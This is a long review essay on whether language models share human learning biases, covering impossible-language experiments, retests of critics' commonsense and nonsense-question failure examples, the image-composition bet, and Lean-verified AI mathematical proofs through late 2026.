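Some of these results say more about the languages than about GPT-2. Suppose that a perfect learner knew the probability $P(s)$ of every English sentence $s$. If a procedure $f$ reorders words in a way that can be undone, the learner can simply give the altered sentence the same probability:

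$$Q(f(s)) = P(s)$$

A perfect learner's perplexity doesn't change under a fixed shuffle or a reversal, because either can be undone. So if GPT-2 does worse on one of them, the difficulty comes from the way GPT-2 learns. A random shuffle can't be undone, and even a perfect learner has to guess which order came up. Ten different words have about 3.6 million orders, and if only one of them makes sense as English, having to guess the order multiplies the per-word perplexity by roughly 4.5. GPT-2 was therefore bound to do worse on the random shuffle, and that result has no bearing on Chomsky's claim.

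Bowers and Mitchell made this objection to the random shuffle in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*. They objected to the fixed shuffles because each sentence length has its own arbitrary order, so a fixed shuffle amounts to many small languages, and any learner would find many languages harder than one. They also argued that a learner that does well on one kind of data must do badly on some other kind, so finding a few hard languages is no surprise. They considered it more important that GPT-2 learned several of the impossible languages almost as easily as English.

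The standard that learning impossible rules falsifies a model of human learning is too strict. The German speakers in Musso's study also learned such rules, so humans themselves would fail it.

Hunter (2025), in *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-based Ones*, found a more basic problem. Linguists are struck by the fact that when related words are apart, the rule that connects them depends on phrases and never on counting. They have never found it striking that languages prefer a marker next to the verb to one four words away. The counting languages have a rule that moves the marker away from the verb, but the control has no such rule, so GPT-2 may simply be better at predicting words that are close together.

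Hunter suggests comparing the counting rule with one that places the marker after the verb's object:

| Counting rule | Phrase rule |
|---|---|
| She paint the old garden fence S | She paint the old garden fence S |
| She paint it with a wide S brush | She paint it S with a wide brush |

The rules give the same result in the first row, where the object happens to be four words long, but different results in the second. Hunter also suggests leaving the control as it is and counting from the end of the subject instead of from the verb. But then the marker would always follow a verb in one language and various kinds of words in the other, which could make the first easier for reasons unrelated to phrases. He argues only that the 2024 experiment didn't make these comparisons, and doesn't predict how a model would do on either. Kallini and Potts have since described his proposals as new candidates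 for testing.

### Beyond English

Two groups tried similar experiments in more languages and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained separate GPT-2 models on the same sentences translated into 12 languages. The English version had about 10 million words, which they equate with a child's first two to five years of input. In 11 of the 12 languages, the real version had a lower average perplexity than all its shuffled and reversed variants at every point they measured. The exception was Italian, where swapping neighbouring words made no significant difference.

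The separation disappeared when all the languages were pooled. Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder for GPT-2 than English with its words shuffled in groups of three. Children learn Arabic without trouble, so perplexity can't directly measure whether people could learn a language. Comparing a language with an altered version of itself is safer, because the content and vocabulary stay the same.

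Ziv and colleagues also made that kind of comparison, with nine languages and six alterations, and found no preference for real languages. The real version was easier to learn on average in 28 of 54 cases, and chance would give 27. Swapping neighbouring words made learning harder in eight of the nine languages, but full reversal did so in only two, and GPT-2 learned reversed English and reversed Italian more easily than the originals. The count shows only which version was easier, and many of the differences were tiny, so it is better evidence that the preference is weak than that it is absent.

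The two groups used different text and divided it into tokens differently. Ziv and colleagues admit that such choices could reverse the results, but argue that a real connection between learning curves and human biases shouldn't depend on them. That is a reasonable demand, but no one has yet shown a connection that holds across such choices.

Results for reversed English conflict. Kallini and colleagues found it slightly harder for models to learn than normal English, and Ziv and colleagues found it easier. Wang and Ma's *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, which first appeared in February 2026, reported that it was much harder, with a training error up to 2.25 times that of normal English. Wang and Ma also tested a rule that placed the negative according to whether the sentence had an odd or even number of words. GPT-2 did worse with this rule on a small set of simple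 sentences, but hardly any worse on the BabyLM text. An older kind of recurrent network performed similarly on all the versions. Wang and Ma ran each condition only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### Slower learning and larger models

Kallini and colleagues suspect that GPT-2's underlying preference is for information locality, meaning that words that help predict one another tend to be close together. People seem to share this preference, probably because their memory for earlier words fades. A transformer can access every earlier word equally easily, so it is less obvious why distance should matter.

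McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, tested the idea with artificial languages built from six symbols. They made the most recent symbols, from one to eight of them depending on the language, useless for predicting the next one, so the model had to look further back. GPT-2 came within 1% of the lowest possible error on every language, but it took longer to learn when the useless stretch was longer. A model that fills in blanks showed no such delay, so the preference for nearby symbols may come from predicting words in order, which people also have to do when they listen.

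Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, found something similar with word orders that are merely rare among human languages. Models learned these orders more slowly than common ones but, on some measures, eventually did about as well on them. If this pattern is general, the "equal facility" claim is wrong about how quickly models learn but closer to right about how well they eventually perform.

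Nearly all these experiments used GPT-2, a model from 2019. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), published in November, tested larger models on the same altered English. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on the altered version than on its control.

| Altered English | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
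| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58.3% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| Even-odd | 30.3% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| Marker four words late | 32.9% | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Partial reversal | 9.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that large models can master impossible languages as long as the meaning can be recovered, and that this fits Chomsky's view better than Kallini's results did. But the Qwen models had already been trained on a huge amount of normal text before they were given any altered sentences. An English speaker can pick up Pig Latin in an afternoon, but that doesn't show that a baby could learn it as a first language. Most of the drop also comes between GPT-2 and the smallest Qwen model, so earlier training may matter more than size.

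The perplexities are suspiciously low. The largest Qwen model scored 3.44 on the random shuffle, but even a learner that already knew the ten words in a sentence would have a perplexity of about 4.5 when guessing their order. The measure probably includes something besides the words, such as the padding added to short sentences, and this would shrink all the gaps.

### The experiment that would separate the two sides

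The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest, since both think that models find some impossible languages hard and others fairly easy. Kallini and colleagues found that GPT-2 can learn a counting rule, and Bowers and Mitchell accept that networks struggle with arbitrary fixed orders. Neither side has an agreed theory of which languages are impossible. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) object that Kallini's ranking of languages from less to more impossible is arbitrary without such a theory. Rules that count words are the only kind that nearly everyone accepts as impossible.

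The disagreement is over whether models share people's supposed preference for rules based on phrases over rules based on counting. Hunter's first comparison would test this, but none of the experiments above made it. Researchers would train networks from scratch on 10 or 100 million words in several languages. Each language would have two versions, one with the marker placed after the object and one with it placed by counting. The marker's average distance from the verb would have to be the same in both, or a preference for nearby words could again explain the result.

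Including a network with a built-in preference for phrases would help to check that the test can detect such a preference. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a possible candidate. It reports that giving a network a language-like starting bias before training it on real text strengthened the network's preference for natural language over altered versions.

If ordinary networks learned the phrase rule much faster than the other rule, they would share the human preference without an innate grammar, and nativists would lose a main reason for thinking people need one. If they learned both rules equally fast, Chomsky would be right about this difference between people and models, at least for networks of that design.

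## The critics' failure examples and how later models handled them

Critics who argue that language models lack common sense have relied more on individual mistakes than on experiments. They publish a prompt along with the model's absurd response. These examples are useful because anyone can try the same prompt on a later model. Later models got most of them right within about three years, but it is harder to tell whether the general weakness behind each example also went away.

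### A bear, a sum and some trophies

Bender and Koller tried two prompts on GPT-2 in December 2019. In the first, a man called Robinson shouts that a bear is chasing him and he has only some sticks, and a survivalist starts to answer. GPT-2 continued the survivalist's answer five times. It suggested that Robinson punch the bear and run to the store, and that he strap the sticks to his chest. The second prompt was "Three plus five equals". GPT-2 answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number.

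The addition example was out of date within months, since GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers in 2020. The request for advice on fending off a bear with sticks is harder to score. Bender and Koller set no standard for good advice, there seems to be no formal retest, and even an expert would have few good options with only a handful of sticks.

Marcus published a list of GPT-2's mistakes in January 2020. GPT-2 gave five as the total of two trophies and one more, and it completed "I grew up in Hamburg. I speak fluent" with "English". *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* reports that GPT-3 handled all of Marcus's examples that it was given. In *My Bet* (June 2022), the blogger Scott Alexander tried nine of them on a newer version of GPT-3 and counted five to seven good answers, depending on how strictly he graded.

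He defended one of the doubtful answers. GPT-3 had completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", which he considered reasonable because people from New Jersey rarely mention that they speak English. When he reworded the prompt to ask for such a person's first language, GPT-3 answered English. A model that continues text can fail a prompt by producing a likely continuation, even if it can give the relevant fact when prompted differently.

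### Cranberry juice

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tried harder problems on GPT-3 in August 2020. OpenAI had refused them access, so someone else ran the prompts. In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), they concluded that GPT-3 had no idea what it was talking about. They listed all 157 tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020) and counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They called these totals "essentially meaningless" because they had designed the prompts to be difficult and had dropped any that a game running on GPT-3 answered sensibly.

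In the best-known prompt, "you" add a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell it because of a cold, and drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis also tried bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant. For these, GPT-3 at its most predictable setting wrote that the drinker ended up in hospital, a continuation they accepted. The detail about the cold makes most sense in a story about poison, so GPT-3's response to the grape juice prompt seems to reflect the pattern of such stories rather than what grape juice is.

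Alexander retried six of the published failures on the newer GPT-3:

| Prompt, shortened | GPT-3, August 2020 | Newer GPT-3, June 2022 | Alexander's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| You drink cranberry juice with a little grape juice in it | You die | You take a sip to see if the taste is ruined | 1 |
| The dining table is wider than the doorway | Saw the door in half | Take the legs off the table | 1 |
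| A lawyer's suit is stained, but a bathing suit is clean | The lawyer wears it to court | The lawyer wears it, with an apology and excuses ready | ½ |
| My clothes are still at the dry cleaner's. Where are they? | "I have a lot of clothes." | At the dry cleaner's | 1 |
| I stirred lemonade with a cigarette, which was a bad idea because | It kept falling on the floor, and then someone founded a cremation association | The ash made the lemonade more bitter | 1 |
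| Don't buy Jack a top, because he has one. He will | "get a top" | "like a bottom" | 0 |

Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that by retesting only failures, Alexander could detect improvement but not decline. The effect can be large. Suppose that a model gets any prompt right half the time, at random. If someone collects six of its failures and tries them again, the chance that it gets at least four right is

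$$\frac{15 + 6 + 1}{64} \approx 34\%$$

although the model hasn't improved at all.

Davis and Marcus therefore reran nearly the whole list, 80 prompts in all. The newer GPT-3 succeeded on 50%, compared with 45% in 2020. Its mistakes were less bizarre, but some were new. In 2020 GPT-3 had answered correctly that if two of six frogs leave a log and three join, there are seven. In 2022 its answer was five. Another prompt described a photograph of several artists, including Gustav Klimt and Andy Warhol, and mentioned that Klimt died in 1918 and Warhol was born in 1928. GPT-3 answered that the photograph dated from 1928 or later, when the correct answer was that it couldn't exist. With only 80 prompts, chance could move the success rate by about ten points, so the results are consistent with either no progress or a fair amount.

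GPT-4's result was much clearer. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that in 2023 the model answered all 15 prompts in Alexander's post correctly. A model with an even chance on each prompt would do that about once in 33,000 attempts, so luck can't explain the result, though memorization might.

### Alexander and Marcus on size

Alexander saw a cycle in these retests. A critic shows that a model fails at a trivial task and concludes that the task requires true intelligence. A bigger model then does the task, and critics find a slightly harder one. He expected the cycle to continue, but said it didn't prove Marcus wrong about true intelligence.

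In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus replied that what mattered was whether the general phenomena recurred, not the specific strings he and Davis had typed. He agreed that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but thought they still lacked "cognitive models of the world" and would therefore keep failing at physical, temporal and causal reasoning. He offered to bet that if OpenAI gave him and Davis unrestricted access to GPT-4, they would find lots of failures within a day.

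Alexander turned down the bet because he expected the same thing. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, he disputed what the failures meant, arguing that each GPT had done better than the last and that Marcus couldn't name a kind of problem that no later version would solve. Alexander also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right against GPT-3's 63%. One child is a tiny sample, but nobody thinks five-year-olds lack a component that adults have. He suspected that brains and networks both build their models of the world from simpler pattern-matching as they gain capacity, though he put the odds at close to even.

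Neither Alexander nor Marcus had evidence about the effect of size alone. Alexander described the newer GPT-3 as bigger, but Marcus identified it as InstructGPT, a product of instruction tuning, which adds no parameters.

Marcus was right that it would be easy to find errors in GPT-4's answers. *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (Arkoudas, 2023) tested the model on 21 new reasoning problems and concluded that it could not reason. But Alexander had also expected such errors, so they couldn't settle his dispute with Marcus.

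### Nonsense questions

*Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* describes a different kind of test. In 2022, Hofstadter and his colleague David Bender (not Emily Bender) asked GPT-3 questions that have no sensible answer. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, GPT-3 answered October 2016. Another of its answers was that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast. Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless" because, he said, GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea.

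Willison (2022), in *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions*, passed on a simple remedy that July, which was to tell GPT-3 to answer nonsense with "yo be real". *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* used this prompt to challenge Hofstadter, and several readers took the result as proof that GPT-3 could recognize nonsense all along. One reader objected that the instruction gives too much away. His argument is easiest to follow with odds:

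$$\text{odds after reading} = \text{odds before reading} \times \text{strength of the evidence}$$

He supposed that normally one question in 10,000 is nonsense. To become 80% sure that a question is nonsense (odds of 4 to 1), a reader needs evidence that multiplies the odds by about 40,000, which takes a good understanding of bridges and countries. If the instructions lead the reader to expect nonsense one time in three, evidence that multiplies the odds by 8 is enough. An odd combination of words, such as "Obama" and "prime number", might provide that much even to a reader with no understanding.

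Davis got mixed results from a similar prompt. GPT-3 answered "yo be real" when he asked for the name of the prophet Amos's pet lobster, but it failed when he asked whether someone can put a tomato on top of their driver's license. About half a year after Hofstadter published his questions, a reader of the same post reported that ChatGPT, which had just come out, handled all of them without the special instruction.

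### Pronouns, stubborn John and letters

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. Davis and two colleagues proposed these pairs in 2012 as a test of common sense, because grammar alone doesn't give the answer. For several years programs did little better than guessing. GPT-3 scored nearly 90% in 2020, and by June 2022 Davis was confident in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* that it would do well on them.

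The two examples from the Times essay are harder to assess, because Chomsky and colleagues reported no failing answer from any model. Reading "John is too stubborn to talk to" correctly requires recognizing that John is the missing object of "talk to". The closest systematic evidence is o1's success at a similar problem, marking where moved words came from. The falling apple is a poor test because many textbooks explain it, and a model could repeat the explanation without being able to apply it.

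Chatbots are known for miscounting letters, and in 2024 they often found only two r's in "strawberry". A year earlier, a user had asked GPT-4 for the third letter of the third word of "What is the third letter of the third word of this sentence". GPT-4 gave the word as "third" and the letter as "i", when the answers are "the" and "e". Marcus wrote at the time that GPT-4 "cannot understand the word 'third'". But another user reported that GPT-4 could give the third digit of the third three-digit prime, which is the 7 in 107, so it could apply "third" to numbers. Its trouble with letters probably came from processing text as tokens rather than individual letters. Reasoning models can avoid this problem by spelling the word out.

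### The image bet

Alexander's exchange with Marcus began with DALL-E 2, an OpenAI model that generates images from written descriptions. The model often confused which object had which property. When Alexander predicted that this would soon improve, a commenter called Vitor replied that solving it would take "an actual internal world model". Alexander and Vitor bet $100 on the question in June 2022.

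The test was to take place on June 1, 2025, with the best image model then available and five descriptions, which asked for:

- a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven with a key in its mouth sits on a woman's shoulder
- an oil painting set in a factory, where a man looks at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
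- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The model would get ten attempts at each, and Alexander would win if at least one attempt was right in every detail for three of the five. These terms were generous. A model that gets a description right only 10% of the time will succeed at least once in ten attempts with probability

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

After three months, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had drawn the cat, the llama and the basketball correctly. (Imagen refused to draw people, so he had substituted robots.) His readers disagreed, and Edwin Chen, who ran a data-labelling company, asked his staff to judge. They accepted only the cat, because the llama's bell looked more like a globe and the basketball looked orange. Alexander then withdrew his claim.

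| Date | Model | Descriptions drawn correctly |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 according to Alexander, 1 according to Chen's staff |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 according to Chen |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 according to Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 |

On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) drew a forecast of 90%, but Chen judged that no model won it that year. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Imagen 3 four out of five, one more than Alexander did.

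Alexander reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try, and that Gwern, the agreed judge, confirmed Alexander had won the bet. Alexander then asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven holding a key, but GPT-4o couldn't get everything right.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted the result of the bet but denied that models had mastered compositionality. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and it failed four times in a row. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. But he also reported that GPT-4o had correctly drawn a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. That prompt wasn't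 among those published for the bet, so GPT-4o can't have succeeded by memorizing them. It could evidently combine several ordinary objects in a new way, but still had trouble with strange bodies and longer lists.

### Were the examples patched or memorized?

Marcus's main objection to all these retests is that the examples had been public for months or years. They could have entered the training data when a developer copied the web, the usual form of contamination. A developer could also have written correct answers to them and trained the model on those, a practice known as patching. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (March 2022) raised this suspicion. GPT-3 had once invented elaborate explanations for a meaningless correlation involving Donald Trump's tweets, but now it gave the same sensible answer every time, that there was no known reason for the correlation.

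OpenAI may have patched some questions, but Davis and Marcus's rerun is good evidence that it hadn't patched their list. Their 157 tests had been online for almost two years, and the newer GPT-3 still failed 32 of 80. Ordinary contamination is also a less obvious explanation than it seems because, as a reader of the GPT-4 post pointed out, the critics' articles print each prompt with the wrong answer, so a model that merely copied its training text should repeat the mistake.

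A proper test for memorization compares a model's scores on the published prompts with its scores on new ones that are equally hard. Suppose an old model got 20% of the published prompts right and a new model gets 95%. If the new model gets 90% of the fresh prompts right, memorization accounts for about 5 points of the gain. If it gets only 25%, memorization accounts for nearly all of it.

OpenAI checked GPT-3's training text for Winograd schemas and found 132 of the 273, but GPT-3 scored less than three points lower on the schemas that weren't there. Alexander tried a similar prompt alongside each of the GPT-2 failures and saw no sign that those specific examples had been patched. Someone else reworded two of the GPT-4 prompts, and GPT-4 did just as well, although two examples are weak evidence. The strongest evidence comes from tests that the models could not have memorized, such as the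 2026 linguistics olympiad, on which Claude Opus 4.8 earned a gold-medal score.

Hofstadter's nonsense questions had stopped working by the end of 2022, but models kept accepting new ones. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company accepted such prompts at least half the time until the second half of 2025, so Marcus's distinction between the specific strings and the general phenomenon was right for about three years. *BullshitBench v2*, by a developer known as petergpt, tests models on 100 new nonsense questions. In May 2026 the chat version of GPT-5.5 clearly rejected 34, partly challenged 39 and accepted the other 27.

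Anthropic's models then began to push back on nonsense more than 70% of the time, so this persistent weakness was not a fixed limit of language models. Arena, which runs comparisons of AI models, inferred that detecting nonsense depends on how a developer trains a model, not on its size or reasoning. Greater size had not fixed the problem, and in most other companies' models, longer reasoning made it worse.

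### The Illusion of Thinking

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee and colleagues at Apple avoided the problem of published prompts by using puzzles they could make as hard as they liked. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so 7 disks need 127 moves and 10 need 1,023. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks and crossing a river.

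Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with similar models that answer without written reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. On easy puzzles, the models without reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. The reasoning models also wrote less as the puzzles approached the difficulty at which they failed, although they had room to write more. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of fundamental limitations.

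Marcus welcomed the paper in his newsletter as support for his argument of the 1990s about the limits of the training space.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) disputed the result within days. (Its human author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing.) It made three main points:

1. **Output limits.** A model can't list more moves than it has room to write. If each move takes 10 tokens and the limit is 64,000, it can solve 12 disks but not 13.
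2. **Unsolvable puzzles.** The river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of travellers when the boat holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues marked models wrong for not solving it.
3. **Programs instead of lists.** When asked for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi, models did well even for sizes at which they had scored zero.

The point about unsolvable puzzles is correct, and those results should not count. Output limits explain only the failures on the largest towers, not why models wrote less when they had room. Writing a program for the Tower of Hanoi doesn't show that models could work out the moves, because that program is a standard exercise that appears many times in their training data. Some failures also involved short, solvable puzzles. One reasoning model managed 31 moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed a river crossing that takes 11, which fits Marcus's explanation,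 since the web probably contains fewer examples of that crossing.

Still, a collapse to zero is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model makes each move correctly with probability $1 - e$, it completes $m$ moves without error with probability $(1 - e)^m$. An error rate of one in a thousand moves gives an 88% chance of solving 7 disks, 36% for 10 disks and practically zero for 15. A person who understood the method perfectly would show the same kind of curve, with a different error rate.

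Later models have also become far better at puzzles they haven't seen. In his July 2025 reply about the image bet, Marcus cited poor scores on ARC-AGI-2, a test built from such puzzles. GPT-6 Astra has since scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3, the test's successor. This is strong evidence against any general limit on solving unfamiliar puzzles, though it doesn't show that Astra could list thousands of moves without a mistake.

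Critics also sometimes publish failures by models that are no longer the best available. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* retested errors Marcus cited in early 2025 and found that reasoning models did much better on those tasks because they can check their own work.

### Errors that remain in late 2026

The most persistent failure in these examples is answering when the right response is "I don't know" or "That makes no sense." The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures part of this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. It takes the questions that a model doesn't answer correctly and calculates how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining:

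$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{declined questions}}$$

Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, from November 2026, gave a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from late October, gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

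The 59% is Astra's rate of wrong guesses on the questions it didn't answer correctly, not on all questions. If it answered 80 of 100 questions correctly, it would guess wrongly on about 12 of the other 20 and decline 8. A low rate alone doesn't make a model useful, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. But the gap between 59% and 4% is large, and both figures come from leading models.

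Small models can be much worse at recognizing a false premise. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (August 2026) audited a language model that runs on the user's device. The model invented an answer to 69% of 110 questions with a false premise, such as a question about something that doesn't exist. The rate for Gemma, another small model, was 43 points lower. The on-device model refused fewer than 1% of ordinary questions, so it wasn't too cautious elsewhere. This is the kind of failure Hofstadter criticized, although this model is far smaller than the leading ones.

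## Whether proof-writing and tool-using systems support the symbolic view

Several of the strongest AI results of 2026 came from systems that fit Gary Marcus's description of neurosymbolic AI. In these systems, a language model wrote a proof in a formal language, and a proof checker, which is an ordinary program, accepted or rejected it. Supporters of the symbolic view expected networks to reason badly without explicit symbols, so whether these results support that view depends on what the checker contributed.

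### How a model works with a proof checker

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Its core, a small program called the kernel, checks every step against fixed logical rules. Users can build on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that people have already written in Lean.

As a toy example, suppose a model has to prove that for every natural number $n$ there is a natural number $m$ with $m^2 = n^2 + 2n + 1$. The exchange could go like this:

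1. The model writes `use n + 1`, which proposes $n+1$ as the value of $m$.
2. Lean substitutes this value and returns what remains to prove, $(n+1)^2 = n^2 + 2n + 1$.
3. The model writes `ring`, which runs a small program for routine algebra. That program finds a proof that the two sides are equal, and the kernel checks it.

If the model had written `use n + 2`, Lean would have accepted that line too, since $n+2$ is a natural number. But `ring` would have failed on $(n+2)^2 = n^2 + 2n + 1$. The model would have received an error message and could have tried another value.

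The line `use n + 1` comes from a proof by an early OpenAI system. OpenAI said that only a neural language model could supply original terms of this kind. Lean can also reject a line whose mathematics is sound. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) shows an unfinished proof that no fraction squared equals 2, in which Lean marked a true line as an error. The line stated that the numerator and denominator of a fraction in lowest terms have no common factor.

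Checking matters most in long proofs, where small error rates add up as they do in the Tower of Hanoi. Suppose that a model gets each of $m$ steps right with probability $q$, has $k$ tries at each, and works with a checker that catches every wrong step. It then gets the whole proof right with probability

$$\left(1 - (1-q)^k\right)^m$$

If each attempt at a step has a $q = 0.9$ chance of being correct, a 100-step proof has about a 1 in 38,000 chance of being correct without a checker, and a 99.9% chance with a checker and five tries per step. Real gains are smaller because models repeat their mistakes, and because Lean checks whether a step is valid but not whether it helps complete the proof.

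Tsoukalas, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, tried this method on 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Their best agent solved nine, at a few hundred dollars per problem. A basic agent that only alternated between writing and checking proofs solved the same nine but cost more on the hardest ones.

### The 2025 Olympiad

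The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems for secondary school students, who have to write full proofs. In July 2025, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI scored 35 points out of 42, reaching the gold-medal standard. Asher (2025), writing on the Lean users' forum, noted that the model had no internet, code or tools, including Lean. According to an OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison, it worked in plain language for hours, whereas o1 had worked for seconds. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think also worked in plain language and got the same score. A system from the company Harmonic did use Lean. All three systems solved five of the six problems.

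This is the best evidence that a network can reason without a symbolic checker, since the plain-language models had to find and write correct proofs for new problems by themselves. But Olympiad proofs are short enough for a person to read in a few minutes. A checker may also have helped to train the models, though they didn't use one in the exam.

### Open problems in 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, posed by Erdős in 1946, which asks how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, mathematicians checked the proof themselves and wrote a 19-page companion paper. OpenAI announced ten more results in August. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company as saying that the model found the arguments, people then used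 it to prepare the manuscripts, and the model put the results into Lean only after that.

OpenAI's work on a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, followed a similar order. Shepherd (2026), in *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI*, reports that about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to propose a solution, and that formalizing and checking it in Lean took another 17. These accounts suggest that the network discovered most of the solution before Lean checked it, though they don't rule out some use of Lean along the way. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, also describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Navier–Stokes proof in Lean does not correspond to the written one, so the last 17 hours may have involved more than translating the written proof into Lean.

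On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. It counted 63% as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average cost as the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, which means it fully solved roughly 6% of them.

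The most important of these results was a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how regularly the prime numbers occur. The hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to $x$ differs from a standard estimate by at most roughly $\sqrt{x}$. OpenAI's model proved a bound of roughly $x^{7/8}$, which allows an error of about $10^{14}$ rather than $10^8$ for primes up to $10^{16}$. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the mathematician Alexander Dunn calls the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

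On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge published no readable version because a draft in ordinary prose ran past 250,000 pages. On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had confirmed that the code compiles, that it proves Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and that several independently written checkers accept the proof. People had written that statement earlier, for the project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025).

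### What Lean contributed

Within a day of the October release, Marcus (2026) complained in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that OpenAI hadn't explained its procedure. In particular, nobody outside the company knew whether the model wrote each proof in one go or went back and forth with Lean. He said the system might be a real step toward AGI, or just "a clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data in a verifiable domain". He went too far in complaining that nothing was known about the failure rate, since OpenAI had published how many problems it tried. But he was right to ask about Lean, and the release didn't answer that question.

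Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that it relied heavily on Lean and Mathlib. Mathlib alone contains over two million lines, written by hundreds if not thousands of people.

He is clearly right that this proof needed a checker. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Even if each had an independent chance of only one in 100,000 of being wrong, the chance that all were right would be about 0.03%. Without Lean, nobody would have had much reason to believe it. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that mathematicians had retracted several AI results that lacked a Lean proof, but none that had one. Most of the October results without Lean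 proofs had survived, though mathematicians had had only six weeks to read them.

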